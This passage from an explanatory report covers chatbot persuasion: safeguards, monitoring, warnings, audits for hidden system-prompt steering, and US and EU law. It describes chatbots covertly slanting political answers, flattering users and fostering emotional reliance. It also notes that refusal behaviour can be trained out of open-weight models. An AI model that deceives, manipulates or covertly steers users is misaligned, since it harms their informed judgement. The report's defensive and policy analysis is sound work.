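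An instruction to be accurate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on identifying who is asking. It made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Built-in safeguards like GPT-5.2's are harder for a customer to remove than an instruction. Neither measure stops a chatbot from misleading people with a one-sided selection of true claims, and determined users can sometimes get around any of these safeguards.

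### Around the model

Monitoring can catch misuse that no single request would reveal. One tweet praising a Kenyan minister looks innocent, but batches of 50 look suspicious. A banned operator loses time and may lose work, but can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot. The developers' reports therefore show that bans disrupt operations, but not how much propaganda the bans prevent.

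Developers also monitor conversations for signs of distress, which is difficult because serious cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of possible suicidal planning. If a detector recognised 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so only about one alert in eight would be right. A false alarm does little harm if it only shows someone a crisis line, but it could do more if a teenager's parents are told.

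Age protections depend on knowing which users are children. Under California's plan, described in *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operating systems will ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, then tell each app which age bracket the user is in. Chatbots that people open in a web browser may not get this signal. For those, draft state rules would allow methods such as facial analysis or an identity document, but would not accept the user's own word. A child who borrows a parent's phone could still pass as an adult.

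### Models that anyone can download

These safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. The tendency to refuse is encoded in the weights, so a user with the right skills can remove it with further training. The developer can't see the conversations, ban the user or recall the copies.

Even a small open model can be made about as persuasive as some commercial ones. But a downloaded model doesn't come with an audience, as ChatGPT does, so a propagandist still has to reach people through social media, websites or text messages. The companies that run those services can act against fake accounts whichever model wrote the posts. They are less likely to stop someone who uses a downloaded model in private conversations.

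Open-weight models also have benefits for safety, because researchers can examine them directly.

### Labels, warnings and checks

Labels are a popular proposal. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, while two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass. The European rule has a large exception for text. Publishers don't have to label an article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

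Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes messages less persuasive in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although almost everyone who saw the label believed it.

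The word "expert" may have made the label more flattering than a legal notice would be. The study also used policies on which few people had firm views. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people who knew advice came from an AI thought less of it but were just as influenced by it. The Debrief also describes a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

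A warning about motives worked better than a label in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Orchinik and Rand (2026). Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read four sentences explaining that chatbots can make mistakes, can be told to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot usually argued against the person's view.

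Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction was only about 2 points out of 100, probably because opinions in the larger experiment had moved less to begin with. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

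These results probably overstate what a permanent notice on a commercial chatbot would achieve. Participants read the warning just before talking with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Someone who saw the same notice in every chat, including those about recipes or spreadsheet formulas, might soon stop reading it. The researchers also didn't test whether the warning made people resist accurate corrections.

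Another experiment suggests that some warnings do make chatbots less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk with 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the model to persuade people while remaining truthful. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

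Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder warning made that drop 23% smaller, and the stronger one made it 28% smaller. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger one. People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring the chatbot. They also trusted AI less afterwards.

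A politician could therefore make supporters less receptive to accurate corrections by calling a chatbot biased. A third group, which read about a general bias that AI companies try to correct, resisted the chatbot less than the groups told that the bias favoured their opponents. Together, the two studies suggest that a warning's effect depends on what people are told about the chatbot's motives, and that a good warning should help them judge arguments rather than reject the source.

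Teaching people about common tactics might do that, but the lessons could also help propagandists. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), falsehoods that AI wrote with knowledge of persuasion strategies were more believable, but briefing the readers more than offset the increase. The readers were simulated by AI, so the test doesn't show how people would respond.

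In the Penn State study described by McVerry, a fact-checking tool for a health chatbot reduced trust only among people who clicked to check the answer. Each of the 477 participants asked the chatbot one question and got a false answer, for example that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose to click, and some had no such tool. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of those who could choose to click did so.

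People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. A required check would reach everyone, but users would find it tiresome if it appeared in every conversation. A developer could require one only for high-stakes answers, such as advice to stop a treatment.

### Outside audits

A company can hide the instructions it gives a chatbot, but as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An outside auditor can therefore look for it without seeing the system prompt or the training data.

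Besides comparing answers over time and between companies, the auditor could send matching requests to argue for and against a policy, to see whether the chatbot gives one side more evidence or refuses one side more often. The auditor could also ask the same question while posing as different kinds of users, to find a slant aimed at particular groups.

Because a chatbot's answers vary, the auditor has to ask many times. Suppose a chatbot normally mentions basic income in 0.5% of its answers about money, and a hidden instruction raises that to 3.5%. In 100 answers, the auditor would expect zero or one mention before the change and three or four after it, a difference that could be chance. In 2,000 answers, the auditor would expect about 10 mentions before and 70 after, which is very unlikely to be chance.

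The questions should also resemble real ones. Velez and colleagues predicted how often the chatbot would bring up basic income by replaying users' earlier conversations with the hidden instruction in place. An auditor could do something similar with conversations that volunteers share. A new test account would miss a slant that appears only after a chatbot has learned about its user, and these conversations would help detect it.

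An audit can show that answers differ, but not why. A chatbot may favour one side because its owner wanted it to, because its sources lean that way, or because the evidence supports that side. When chatbots disagree, the auditor can't assume that the average answer is neutral. A sudden change in a chatbot's answers on one political topic, with no relevant news, would be much stronger evidence of deliberate steering.

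### What the law covers

Few of the new AI laws deal with persuasion, and those that do cover only certain harms or certain users.

| Law or code | When it applies | Does it cover persuasion or manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Since February 2025 | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Yes, for the most advanced models of companies that sign |
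| New York companion law | Since 5 November 2025 | No |
| California SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | No |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Not as a risk in itself |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Probably not |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | From 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Yes, for some manipulation of children |

The European ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system also seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended to distort the person's behaviour. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

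Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban is hard to apply to the harms in dispute. A man who stops taking his blood-pressure tablets after talking to a flattering chatbot may suffer significant harm, but it would be hard to show that the chatbot used a purposefully manipulative technique. Deception would be easier to show if a chatbot secretly slanted its answer about a ballot measure, but regulators would have to decide whether a changed vote counts as significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidance, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

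Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under the code, companies choose many of the tests and limits themselves.

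American laws on advanced models are mainly about catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The risk of a chatbot shifting an election would not meet that definition. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take a similar approach. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but these will cover how companies manage catastrophic risks and need not examine their chatbots' political answers.

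Companion-chatbot laws come closer to regulating everyday influence. New York's was the first, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human when users might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

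Lawmakers removed two requirements from SB 243 before it passed. One was a duty to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of keeping people engaged, described in a California Legislature (2025) analysis of the July draft. The other was regular independent audits, described in another California Legislature analysis.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, brings back versions of both for children. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging the child from taking a health concern to an adult. By default, they must turn off memory of past conversations and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. The time limits would mostly affect unusually heavy users.

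Companies must complete their first independent audit by January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later. Public prosecutors can sue over violations, and so can children who suffer actual harm. An earlier version included a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, close to the duty of care that critics have sought. The final law has more specific requirements instead. The enacted text seems to leave a gap, because it removes SB 243's special rules for minors in January 2027, six months before most of the new ones begin.

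The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI helped negotiate the bill and then supported it, a year after favouring efforts to stop states from regulating AI. A company that excludes children must still either check ages or apply the protections to everyone, and must publish how it does so. Forlini is therefore only partly right to say that Anthropic avoided having to comply because it doesn't allow users under 18.

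These American AI laws give adults little protection from manipulation. General consumer law adds some protection, and states have used it to sue OpenAI for alleged deception.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of regulation argue that a law against persuasive chatbots would restrict speech. The US First Amendment gives political argument especially strong protection, and users have an interest in hearing it. A government with the power to ban manipulative answers could use it against answers that embarrass it. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked on free-speech grounds most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material.

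Supporters of regulation reply that a chatbot is a product and doesn't have a citizen's rights. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, another federal judge declined to treat the output of the chatbot service Character.AI as protected speech. That ruling did not settle the question. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, its developer may have one, and its users may have a right to receive what it writes.

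The law can regulate concealment without judging the arguments a chatbot makes. It could require a company to disclose any instruction to promote a candidate or policy, whichever side the instruction favours, much as election laws require advertisers to say who paid for a political advertisement. Chatbots could still give one-sided arguments to users who asked for them. The rule could be challenged in court because it would compel companies to speak, but it would give officials less power over political opinions than a ban on manipulation would. It would be harder to apply to a slant that came from training, because there might be no single instruction to disclose.
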